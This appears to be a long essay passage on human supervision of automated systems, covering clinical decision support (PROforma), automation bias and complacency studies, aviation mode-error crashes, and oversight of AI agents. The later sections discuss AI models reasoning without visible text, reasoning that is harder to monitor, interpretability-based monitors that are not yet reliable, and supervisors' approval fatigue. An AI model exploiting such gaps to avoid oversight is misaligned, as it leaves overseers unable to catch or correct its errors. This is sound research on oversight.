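In an example from Hammond and colleagues, B is giving cisplatin and A is giving gentamicin, so the rule forbids the gentamicin. If no other antibiotic would work, the last condition fails and the rule doesn't apply, so the doctor has to weigh the danger of the infection against the danger to the kidneys.

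Because the rule is general, nobody has to think of each dangerous pair of drugs in advance. CORDIS describes a later European project that planned to use these "safety axioms" against unforeseeable hazards. The rule can only partly do this, because it can catch a combination that nobody had considered but not a side effect missing from the knowledge base.

The same rules applied to the doctor. In OaSiS, the program that Hammond and colleagues were building, the doctor could change the recommended treatment, but the program checked the change and was supposed to replace an unsuitable one with something safer. They called the outcome a negotiated plan and did not say who should prevail if the doctor insisted. This is hard to reconcile with Fox's demand for overriding control. A doctor whose changes the program can refuse does not have final authority, even if patients and courts still expect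 the doctor to answer for the treatment.

Hammond and colleagues were also trying out a logic with separate symbols for actions that are safe, recommended, authorised or obligatory. An investigator would want to distinguish these, because a doctor who gives a safe drug that the trial does not authorise has made a different mistake from one who gives an authorised drug that turns out to be unsafe.

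### PROforma and "Safe and Sound"

This line of work led to PROforma, a language for writing clinical guidelines as programs. Fox explains in *The CREDO stack* that a PROforma program consists of four kinds of task. Enquiries collect information, decisions choose between options, actions affect the outside world, and plans group the other tasks. Every task has a stated goal and conditions under which it may start. A decision also contains its options, patterns for building arguments about them, and rules for recommending one.

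The usual display for a decision is a single page of options. The doctor can open an option to see the arguments, each marked with a green dot if it is in favour or a red dot if it is against, and can open an argument to see its evidence. This covers much of the 1990 list. The reliability of the procedure is harder to display, because somebody has to measure it first.

Fox reported that a program for teams treating breast cancer made recommendations that followed best practice significantly more often than the teams did alone. Wyatt (2022), in *Recollections of John Fox*, counts 16 published studies of PROforma systems that showed clinical benefit, some of them randomised trials. These results are good evidence for the advice but weaker evidence for displaying the arguments behind it, because a program that is usually right will improve care even if doctors accept its advice without reading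 the arguments.

The person responsible for a decision may depend heavily on the information a system sends them. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes a system in which patients with high blood pressure measured it at a pharmacy. The program recommended further monitoring or a change of medication, and sent its recommendation and the measurements to a practitioner with the authority to prescribe. Except in urgent cases, the patient did not visit the doctor, so the practitioner answered for a prescription without having examined the patient. A symptom that the program's questions did not cover might go unreported.

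Fox and the computer scientist Subrata Das brought the programme together in a book, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* (2000). In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, a summary sent to other researchers, Fox (2001) explains that they built on formal logic because their programs were for real patients and they wanted design tools with foundations strong enough to give "some guarantees of quality and integrity". The book sets out the PROforma method, then the safety questions, then the mathematics. It also discusses autonomous agents at length, although the programme began with a call for a supervisor.

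### Agents fit to act alone

Fox had wanted such agents from the start. He and Krause complained that decision theorists and the builders of decision aids assumed that a knowledgeable user would supervise the process. They called this "a serious omission" and argued that researchers should try to build systems that could work without outside help. One reason was scientific, since researchers don't discover the gaps in a system if they always rely on a person to fill them.

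They defined an autonomous decision maker as one that can ask and answer questions about its surroundings and about what it should do to achieve its goals. They listed the questions: What is the problem? What do I know that is relevant? What are the options? What justifies this belief, and is the argument still valid? Am I thinking about the decision in the right way? Fox had drawn up a similar list for human supervisors a year earlier, which also covered goals, data, options, assumptions and methods.

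A program that can lay out its assumptions for a doctor can also check them itself. In the example, a program that treated its record of recent treatment as an assumption might check whether another hospital had treated the patient, and find out about the cisplatin without a doctor's help. The better a program meets Fox's first requirement, the less it seems to need the supervisor in his second. Fox later described RED's aim as an architecture for agents that people could trust to make decisions and carry out plans, and that would be at least as competent as human agents at comparable tasks.

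The two aims are consistent if the right to overrule the program is only a means to good decisions, because a more trustworthy program could then make that right unnecessary. They conflict if patients are entitled to have a person answer for their treatment no matter how good the program is. Fox never clearly chose between these views. In 1991 he and Krause gave autonomous systems a lower priority "for the moment", and the medical systems they were building still gave advice.

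### Readers who cannot judge the reasons

The weakest point in the argument is step 3, which assumes that people who see the reasons can judge them. Nicholls objected that few users could, and that displaying the reasons might only make a wrong answer look right. In *Book reviews*, he also observed that developers deliberately made these programs seem natural and human, which made their mistakes more plausible than those of ordinary software.

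Fox could reply that he had asked for a *skilled* supervisor, and that a cancer specialist can judge an argument about cisplatin even if a patient can't. But medical skill helps only with the arguments on the screen. If nobody had entered the fact that gentamicin can harm the kidneys, the screen would show an argument for the drug and none against it, and by Fox and Krause's definitions gentamicin would rise from possible to plausible. A gap like this makes an option look better, and nothing on the screen shows that anything is missing.

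People can even fail to follow an argument they wrote themselves. *Knowledge engineering in the communication of information for safety critical systems* (Gurr, 1997) describes a safety-critical system in which two stores received data and a third component, the voter, read both on request. The designers described the system in a formal notation for concurrent processes. They expected a certain sequence of events to trip the system, but a checking tool showed that the sequence could pass without a trip or an error report. They had assumed that the voter would finish answering a request before anything else happened. Nobody had written this assumption down, and peer review had not caught it.

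A diagram of the voter's states made the assumption easy to see. It also exposed a separate mistake that let the voter return to normal operation after a warning that should have stopped it. Gurr concluded that the most important thing to communicate about a formal safety argument is its assumptions, and that different readers need different presentations. In a study of Stanford students learning logic with a graphical program, those good at analytical reasoning did extremely well, while others of generally equal ability did very badly on some of the tests.

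Gurr's case supports Fox's decision to put assumptions on his list, but it also shows the list's limit, since a program can display only the assumptions that somebody has recorded. Gurr also cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that arguments for the safety of computer systems ultimately appeal to authority. At some point the reader accepts someone's word that a test was adequate or that a model matches the real system. The reader still has to trust that person even when an explanation identifies them.

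Later experiments support much of what Nicholls feared. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) cites two from 2021 as evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In the other, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance by making people think before they accepted an answer, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

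Language models produce the same effect. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This suggests that the links from each argument to its evidence were a better safeguard than the arguments alone, provided that doctors followed them. The result does not refute Fox, because the participants were not specialists judging cases in their own field.

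Jerry and colleagues propose a design that relies less on the reader's judgement of an explanation. A language model writes medication instructions for patients in plain language, and automatic checks compare the text with the structured prescription data. If the dose, timing or way of taking the drug does not match, or a warning is missing, the text must go to a human reviewer before release. The system logs what triggered the review and the reviewer's reasons. The reviewer starts from a specific discrepancy and doesn't have to decide whether a fluent paragraph sounds right. Jerry and colleagues have not yet tested the design with users, and it works only where there is an independent record to check against.

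### Reading a model from the inside

PROforma had an advantage over language models because the arguments it displayed were the ones it had used to reach its recommendation. A language model can also write out its reasoning, but that text is part of its output, and the calculation that determines the answer may happen elsewhere in the network. An investigator may therefore read a plausible explanation that does not describe how the model reached its answer.

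This problem is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, people who can read only a model's words may catch fewer of its problems.

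Alternatively, researchers can read the network's internal activity directly. Anthropic's Jacobian lens does this at the layers between input and output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers average such tables over many positions in text and use the result to translate the activity at a layer into the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute mostly noise. They grouped similar patterns of activity, calculated a table for each group and largely discarded the groups that gave poor readings. The improved lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

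In the prescribing example, a tool of this kind might reveal that the concept of kidney damage was active in a model when it recommended gentamicin, although its written answer never mentioned kidney damage. That would be valuable to an investigator, but a list of active concepts is much less than Fox asked for, because it does not show which concepts counted for the drug, which counted against it, or why the first group outweighed the second.

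A full account of that kind is no longer the main goal at two of the leading laboratories. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith (2025), with Neel Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind, announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey's team made a similar change a year later because a complete description of a model's mechanisms had been hard to achieve, while translating internal activity into text was proving workable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in its deployed systems, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The team also uses its methods to investigate incidents of model misbehaviour. With today's models, engineers can therefore only partly meet Fox's requirement that people be able to find the reasons for an error, and researchers are still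 working on it.

### From duty of care to regulation

It is unfair to make the person at the screen answer for everything if that person often cannot judge the reasons for a program's advice. Fox and Thomson (2003), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked who would be liable for a program's bad advice: its designers, the people who supplied the medical knowledge, or the clinician who made the final decision. They found no case law. Their legal advice was that a supplier would almost certainly owe a duty of care to patients and to the clinicians who used the program in good faith, and that disclaimers would give little protection.

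They proposed that developers match their precautions to the risk. At the start of a project, developers would analyse the program and assign it to one of four levels. A program that might recommend a drug dangerous for a particular patient, as in the gentamicin case, would be at the most serious level, and one that could not affect anyone's health would be at the least serious. For the first three levels, developers would manage safety as a separate task throughout the project. Where the risk to patients was significant, they would write a safety case and make a summary available inside the program. Other options included an audit trail of data and decisions, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and "guardian" functions that could step in if a clinician's decision looked wrong or a hazard went unattended. The audit trail serves Fox's first requirement of 1990. The guardian functions reverse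 the second, because the program supervises the person.

Few companies took this up. Luke Muehlhauser later interviewed Fox for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the interview, *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox said that his attempts to have commercial systems actively manage safety had not gained enough support. He had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care, as makers of drugs and medical equipment must, and he now called this naïve. He said that companies concentrated on getting and keeping customers, and that safety "always takes a back seat". He was surprised at how sure software developers were that the worst would not happen, or that it would be somebody else's responsibility if it did.

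Fox came to think that the AI industry would probably need regulation much like that of the drug industry, and he advised researchers to help shape the rules before others wrote them. Such regulation would differ from his requirements of 1990. A drug company has to show in trials that its product is safe and effective, but regulators have approved many drugs whose workings nobody fully understood. An AI system could pass a similar test without being able to show its options, assumptions or methods. The manufacturer would answer for the system's overall record, but a patient harmed by a particular decision might never learn the reason for it.

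## The objection that supervising a machine weakens the supervisor

The arguments from reliability, foresight and answerability all depend on a person staying able to catch the machine's errors. Human-factors researchers, many of whom wanted people to keep command, gave the strongest reasons to doubt that this ability lasts. They argued that someone who spends months watching a machine work correctly gets worse at noticing when it fails and at taking over from it. If so, an operator with full authority and a working override can still give a plant little protection.

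### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) made this objection in *Ironies of Automation*, writing mostly about process plants. She began with designers who consider operators unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. Designers also make mistakes, so some of the human error moves to the design stage. They also leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, regardless of whether people do those tasks well or the tasks fit together. Most of these tasks involve monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

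Taking over from the machine requires practice. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while novices overcorrect and make the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when, so an expert who has only watched for a year may perform like a novice. Such an operator can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy corrections. The plant is probably already malfunctioning when the operator takes over, so the task requires more skill than usual.

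Operators' ability to diagnose faults declines in a similar way. People recall knowledge quickly if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this practice. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need a current picture of the plant. In manually controlled plants, some came in up to half an hour before their shift to build one, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

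Bainbridge thought people could not monitor automated systems in the usual way. She cited Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments, in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour if very little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did over the Pacific.

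Finally, Bainbridge argued that supervising the computer is "an impossible task". Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting the computer's answers.

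That claim is too strong in general, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who couldn't write a railway timetable can still see when one puts two trains on the same track at the same time. A supervisor may also know something the computer doesn't, as the doctor with the cisplatin letter did. The task is nearly impossible only when the supervisor has no extra information and no simple test for a bad answer.

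Bainbridge expected automated plants to keep human operators, partly because some tasks cost too much to automate and partly because the public would not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in it. Her paper draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own. It mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, but the operators were also getting the practice that, by her argument, they needed.

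### Multiplying two failure rates

If the supervisor's only effect is to catch errors, the chance of harm is the chance that the machine errs times the chance that the person misses the error. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine errs once in 1,000 cases and the person misses 1 error in 10. Harm then occurs in 1 case in 10,000. If the person comes to trust the machine and misses 5 errors in 10, harm occurs in 5 cases in 10,000. That is five times the rate claimed in the safety case, even though the machine's error rate has not changed.

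Improving the machine may reduce harm less than engineers expect if it makes the supervisor less vigilant. Suppose the machine errs in 1 case in 1,000 and an alert supervisor misses 1 error in 10, so harm occurs in 10 cases in 100,000. Engineers then reduce the error rate to 1 in 10,000, but the supervisor, who now almost never sees an error, misses 9 in 10. Harm still occurs in 9 cases in 100,000, although the machine errs only a tenth as often.

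Engineers can also get the calculation wrong when nobody is complacent. They need to know how often the supervisor misses the errors that this particular machine makes. A supervisor might miss 1 fault in 10 overall but 6 in 10 of the obscure ones. If the machine fails 1 time in 1,000, and only on obscure faults, the combined failure rate is 6 in 10,000, six times what the overall figure would give. Neural networks that vote have the same problem when they all fail on the same difficult inputs.

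The formula also limits what the objection can prove. If the supervisor misses every error, the system fails as often as the machine alone, in 1 case in 1,000. Supervision increases the danger only if the supervisor overrules correct answers, or if designers rely on the supervisor and leave out other safeguards. And if a person working alone would err in 1 case in 100, the machine with its inattentive supervisor, at 5 in 10,000, is still twenty times safer. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to rely less on the supervisor, rather than to reject automation. How much less depends on the second figure, which researchers began to measure in the 1990s.

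### Missing what the machine does not report

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments on a flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of these. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. The program corrected most of them, and the participants had to find and correct the rest. The participants knew the program was imperfect.

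The program handled 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some participants, 9 for others, and alternated between the two rates for the rest. All the groups began at about the same level, but from the second block onwards the people with the alternating program caught significantly more of the faults it missed. After the fourth block they caught more than 80 per cent, while those with a constant program stayed at a low level. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used a constant program improved but did not catch up.

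People monitored the program that missed 7 of 16 faults no better than the one that missed 2. This result fits the prediction by Parasuraman and colleagues that people would form an early view of a consistent machine and stop questioning it, but not the simpler idea that a better machine makes a worse supervisor. However, even the better program missed one fault in eight, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about machines that fail once in several thousand cases.

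When watching the gauges was their only task, people did it very well, whether or not the program's reliability was constant. They could see the faults, but missed them when other work competed for their attention. "Complacency" is a slightly unfair word for this, because the experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. The single-task result does not contradict Mackworth, because each session lasted only 30 minutes.

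An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine has not reported it. A commission error is following a machine's instruction when better evidence contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students, again with a simulated flight. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, it failed to announce 6 and gave a false instruction on another 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

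| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Subtracting the first row from the last gives the score on the 12 events where the aid failed. Students with the aid got fewer than 6 of these right, while students without it got almost all 12. The aid still helped overall, because students who had it got about 11 more right on the other 88 events and about 6 fewer on these 12. It would do more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 were about twice as harmful as a mistake on one of the others. That is plausible in a real cockpit, where the events a warning system misses may be the unusual ones.

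On average, the students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Nearly a quarter of them still followed all six false instructions, and only one student followed none. Since these students already believed the aid was less reliable than it was, telling people that a machine is fallible may do little good.

Students taking part for course credit have little at stake, so their errors may not show how professionals behave. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) defined the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. They had airline pilots used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. The pilots made these errors too, and when they explained their decisions afterwards, they were liable to "remember"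 expected cues that had not been there. Investigators should therefore not rely on an operator's memory of the display to establish what a decision was based on.

Mosier and colleagues also tested whether accountability helps. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may simply mean that careful pilots feel more responsible. Either way, the results count against the idea that naming a person to answer for a machine's decisions will make that person check them.

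### Accepting a poor plan

A person can also check a machine's answer conscientiously and still accept a bad one. Layton and colleagues compared three versions of their flight-planning program in an experiment with 30 airline pilots. In the first, pilots sketched their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. The second also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third, the most automated, had all these features and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

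The researchers chose one of the four test flights, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer handled it badly. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose this route, compared with three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received it automatically.

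These numbers are weak evidence. With groups of ten, a gap at least as large as one against four would arise by chance about three times in ten. The pilots also thought aloud, and their comments are more informative. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions explored other kinds of route in detail. Several turned down a western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, saw no other option and went back to the computer's suggestion, without considering how uncertain the forecast was around the suggested route. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected blind over-reliance as an explanation. These pilots had not examined the suggestion for faults in the way they had examined the alternative.

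On other flights, some of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose worse ones. When strong winds made a northern detour better, four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Of the 20 pilots with the computer's help, 19 went north. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher flew round the storm to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than on the sensible western route. An airline would have to weigh such routine losses against the computer's occasional dangerous suggestion.

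### Taking over, minutes or years later

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied what happens when a machine fails and a person has to take over. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, at levels ranging from advice, through approval and veto, to full automation. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was happening and what it implied) took longer to make decisions. People's situation awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of low awareness was that people had changed from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers.

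This loss appeared within a single experiment, too quickly to be the gradual decline in skill that Bainbridge also described. The supervisors had instead lost track of the current situation. A surgeon who walks into an operation halfway through has a similar problem, but still has the skill to operate and can catch up in a few minutes if the patient can wait.

Laboratory studies lasting a few hours can hardly detect the loss of skill. In another study, Parasuraman and colleagues automated a task for ten minutes at a time and found no lasting drop in performance after people returned to manual control, but ten minutes is too short to forget how to use a joystick. Better evidence came later from studies of pilots. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking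 they need in unexpected situations. The same year, Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even when they seldom practised it, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If this is typical, Bainbridge was right about diagnosis but may have been too pessimistic about manual control.

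### Misuse, disuse and abuse

By 1997 there were enough findings of this kind for Parasuraman and Victor Riley to propose a vocabulary for them in *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). *Misuse* means relying on automation too much, as Skitka's students did when they followed false instructions. *Disuse* means neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate a function without regard for how people will perform afterwards, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge had complained about this, and Parasuraman and Riley noted that it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

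Disuse commonly results from false alarms, which are hard to avoid when real faults are rare. Suppose an alarm system makes 10,000 checks, and a real fault is present during only one of them. The system detects 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other checks. It will give about 100 false alarms and about one real one, so an operator who ignores every alarm will be right 99 times in 100. Designers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more real faults.

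The distinction matters because warnings about over-reliance may lead operators to ignore good advice. Workload also affects how much operators rely on the machine. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper in which Sinaiko found that people let the computer assign most tasks when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. In Parasuraman's experiments, by contrast, people who were busy with other tasks left the machine unchecked. One difference may be that Sinaiko's operators considered the decisions their own, whereas Parasuraman's participants had been told to attend to something else.

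### Training, practice and a larger share of the work

Few researchers concluded that people should stop supervising. Most looked for ways to keep supervisors competent, such as training. Skitka tested training in an experiment that also compared people working alone with crews of two. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following false instructions) but not omission errors (missing events the machine failed to report), probably because a trained person can check an instruction but has no cue to look for an unreported event. Pairs made both kinds of error about as often as single people did, so an airline or hospital should not assume that two supervisors will catch twice as much as one.

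Bainbridge wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. If that was impossible, they should practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but teaching fast reactions takes an accurate and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. She also observed that the most successful systems may need the most training, because their operators get so little practice with real faults. Managers are likely to resist spending more on operators when they seem least needed.

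Parasuraman's results suggest that making the machine less consistent could also help. In that experiment, people monitored the machine better when its reliability varied, and person and machine together detected more faults. But no regulator would approve a protection system whose reliability dropped every ten minutes to keep its operators alert. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to improve vigilance, because operators would stop trusting it.

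Others wanted to give people a more active role. The technicians whom Roth and colleagues studied did worse when they only served the expert system, and Layton and colleagues found that pilots who had to draw each leg of a route noticed how uncertain the weather was. Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, summarise a 1994 workshop in Cambridge on computer assistants for military cockpits. Aircrew there accepted such assistants as long as they caused no surprises and the crew was always in charge, and they did not want to become "tag along button pushers". But being in charge is not enough, because a pilot can have complete authority and still do nothing for hours.

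Keeping the operator active also has drawbacks. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators went on making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it was working. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. The division of work that gives the best results in normal operation may therefore prepare people poorly for a failure, and designers have to decide how much everyday performance to give up for better recovery.

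The traditional way to divide the work was to give people and machines the tasks that each does best. Bainbridge objected that this ignores how people keep their skills, since taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Fifteen years later, the British nuclear study group of which she was a member recommended a division quite close to the traditional one. By her own earlier argument, the people left to handle unanticipated situations would need a great deal of practice. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she preferred to let the machine do it. She thought that failures developing within seconds, which no supervisor could handle, required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences were unacceptable. Other proposals were to improve displays and to move tasks between person and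 machine during operation.

### Supervising AI agents

Today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, put their users in much the same position that Bainbridge described. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite her in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. Users may then develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Billings worried about the same habit in management by consent, although a pilot had to consent only a few times in a flight.

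Mitchell and colleagues draw on other people's studies, including one in which experienced programmers who supervised coding agents took an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests leave something out. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in points where users must stop and think, and employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skill at the underlying work. These are largely the remedies of the 1980s and 1990s, and the evidence for them is still mixed.

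In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves out unexpected kinds of error. The study examined how people experienced the work and what support they wanted, so it gives no rate of missed errors for the calculation.

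The clearest recent figures on loss of skill come from medicine. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. If using the AI caused the fall, the doctors had lost some of their skill within months.

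A person who checks an AI system may also miss what the system misses. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous condition. When Shin asked for everything significant, the models almost always reported the second condition. When Shin asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, four models reported the second condition in only 8 to 53 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, and one leading model in the wider study was largely unaffected. People can miss things in the same way. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, 83 per cent of radiologists looking for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into a scan.

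If a doctor and a model are both focused on the nodule, they will tend to miss the same things, and multiplying their separate error rates will make the pair look much safer than it is. Wrong advice also does harm. Shin cites an experiment in which doctors who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did about 40 per cent worse than those who received accurate advice. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague made no difference, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to accept advice.

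Shin's remedy was to have a separate AI process review each case with an open question. In a trial with 24 scenarios, the reviewer recovered every finding the first model had left out. Such a reviewer does not get bored, and it can examine every case. But it is also an alarm in Bainbridge's sense, and a hospital that relied on it would need a way to tell if it had stopped working.

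## What the interface must show and allow

An alert, practiced operator can still respond only to what the displays show and act only through the controls the designers provided. The captain of the China Airlines 747 had a switch to disconnect the autopilot, but the aircraft was already rolling over by the time he used it.

If an operator needs *n* seconds to notice a problem, *u* seconds to understand it and *a* seconds to act, the authority to overrule a machine is useful only when *n* + *u* + *a* is less than *T*, the time left before the harm is done. Designers can seldom increase *T*, but the interface affects *n*, *u* and *a*.

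The interface must show what the machine is doing, so that the operator can notice a problem, and what it will do next, so that the operator has time to respond. It must also show why the machine is acting that way, because a wrong setting needs to be changed, while a broken sensor may mean the machine has to be switched off. The controls must do what the operator expects, quickly enough to matter. The display must also show when the machine is near the limit of what it can handle, because the operator may soon have to take over. Inagaki gives a similar list for displays, covering the automation's intention, its reasons, its picture of the situation and its limits. Five accidents of the 1980s and 1990s show what can happen when one of these is missing.

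### Mode errors at Strasbourg and Toulouse

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was descending towards Strasbourg on autopilot. The pilots used the same knob and display window to set either the angle or the rate of descent, and a button switched between the two modes. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, "-3.3" in the window meant a path sloping down at 3.3 degrees, and "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The captain had briefed a path of 3.3 degrees, which at approach speed is about 800 feet a minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

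The French investigators could not establish with any certainty why the aircraft descended so steeply (Commission of Investigation, *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile*, 1993, chapter on the *Direct Causes of the Accident*). They thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either confused the modes or set a wrong value, and very improbable that the control unit had failed. Many later accounts, including Inagaki's, state as a fact that the pilot chose the wrong mode.

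Whatever the reason, the crew did not notice that the aircraft was descending four times too fast. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it, which left some 15 seconds to understand the problem and pull up. The commission partly blamed the two pilots, who hardly spoke, left out required checks, and concentrated on lining up with the runway after a late change of plan. But it also found fault with the display. The aircraft showed which mode was active, as the certification rules required, but in small letters and figures that a pilot had to look at directly and then decode. The navigation screen drew the aircraft's position on a map, but no display plotted its height against the ground ahead.

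In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the commission asked for a picture of the vertical path as well, and for certification tests that take account of likely human error. It doubted that training could solve the problem, since any crew may sometimes check less carefully. Later A320 displays show "-3300" for the vertical speed. The aircraft also had no ground proximity alarm. Air Inter had tried early versions in the 1970s but left them out because they gave too many false alarms, an example of what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse.

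On 30 June 1994, an Airbus crew at Toulouse was testing how the A330's autopilot would cope with an engine failure just after take-off. They had left the target altitude at 2,000 feet. According to Inagaki, the autopilot calculated how to level off there while both engines were running and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute, fast enough to cover 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. Eight seconds after take-off, the captain cut the left engine to idle. At the same moment, the autopilot switched to altitude-capture mode without anyone selecting it, and the pilots did not notice.

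On one engine the aircraft could climb at only about 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the climb it had already calculated. This mode had no limit on the nose angle, which reached about 32 degrees. BAAA, an air accident archive, records that the speed fell to 100 knots, when the aircraft needed at least 118 to stay controllable on one engine. The captain disconnected the autopilot and partly recovered, but the aircraft was too low, and all seven people on board died.

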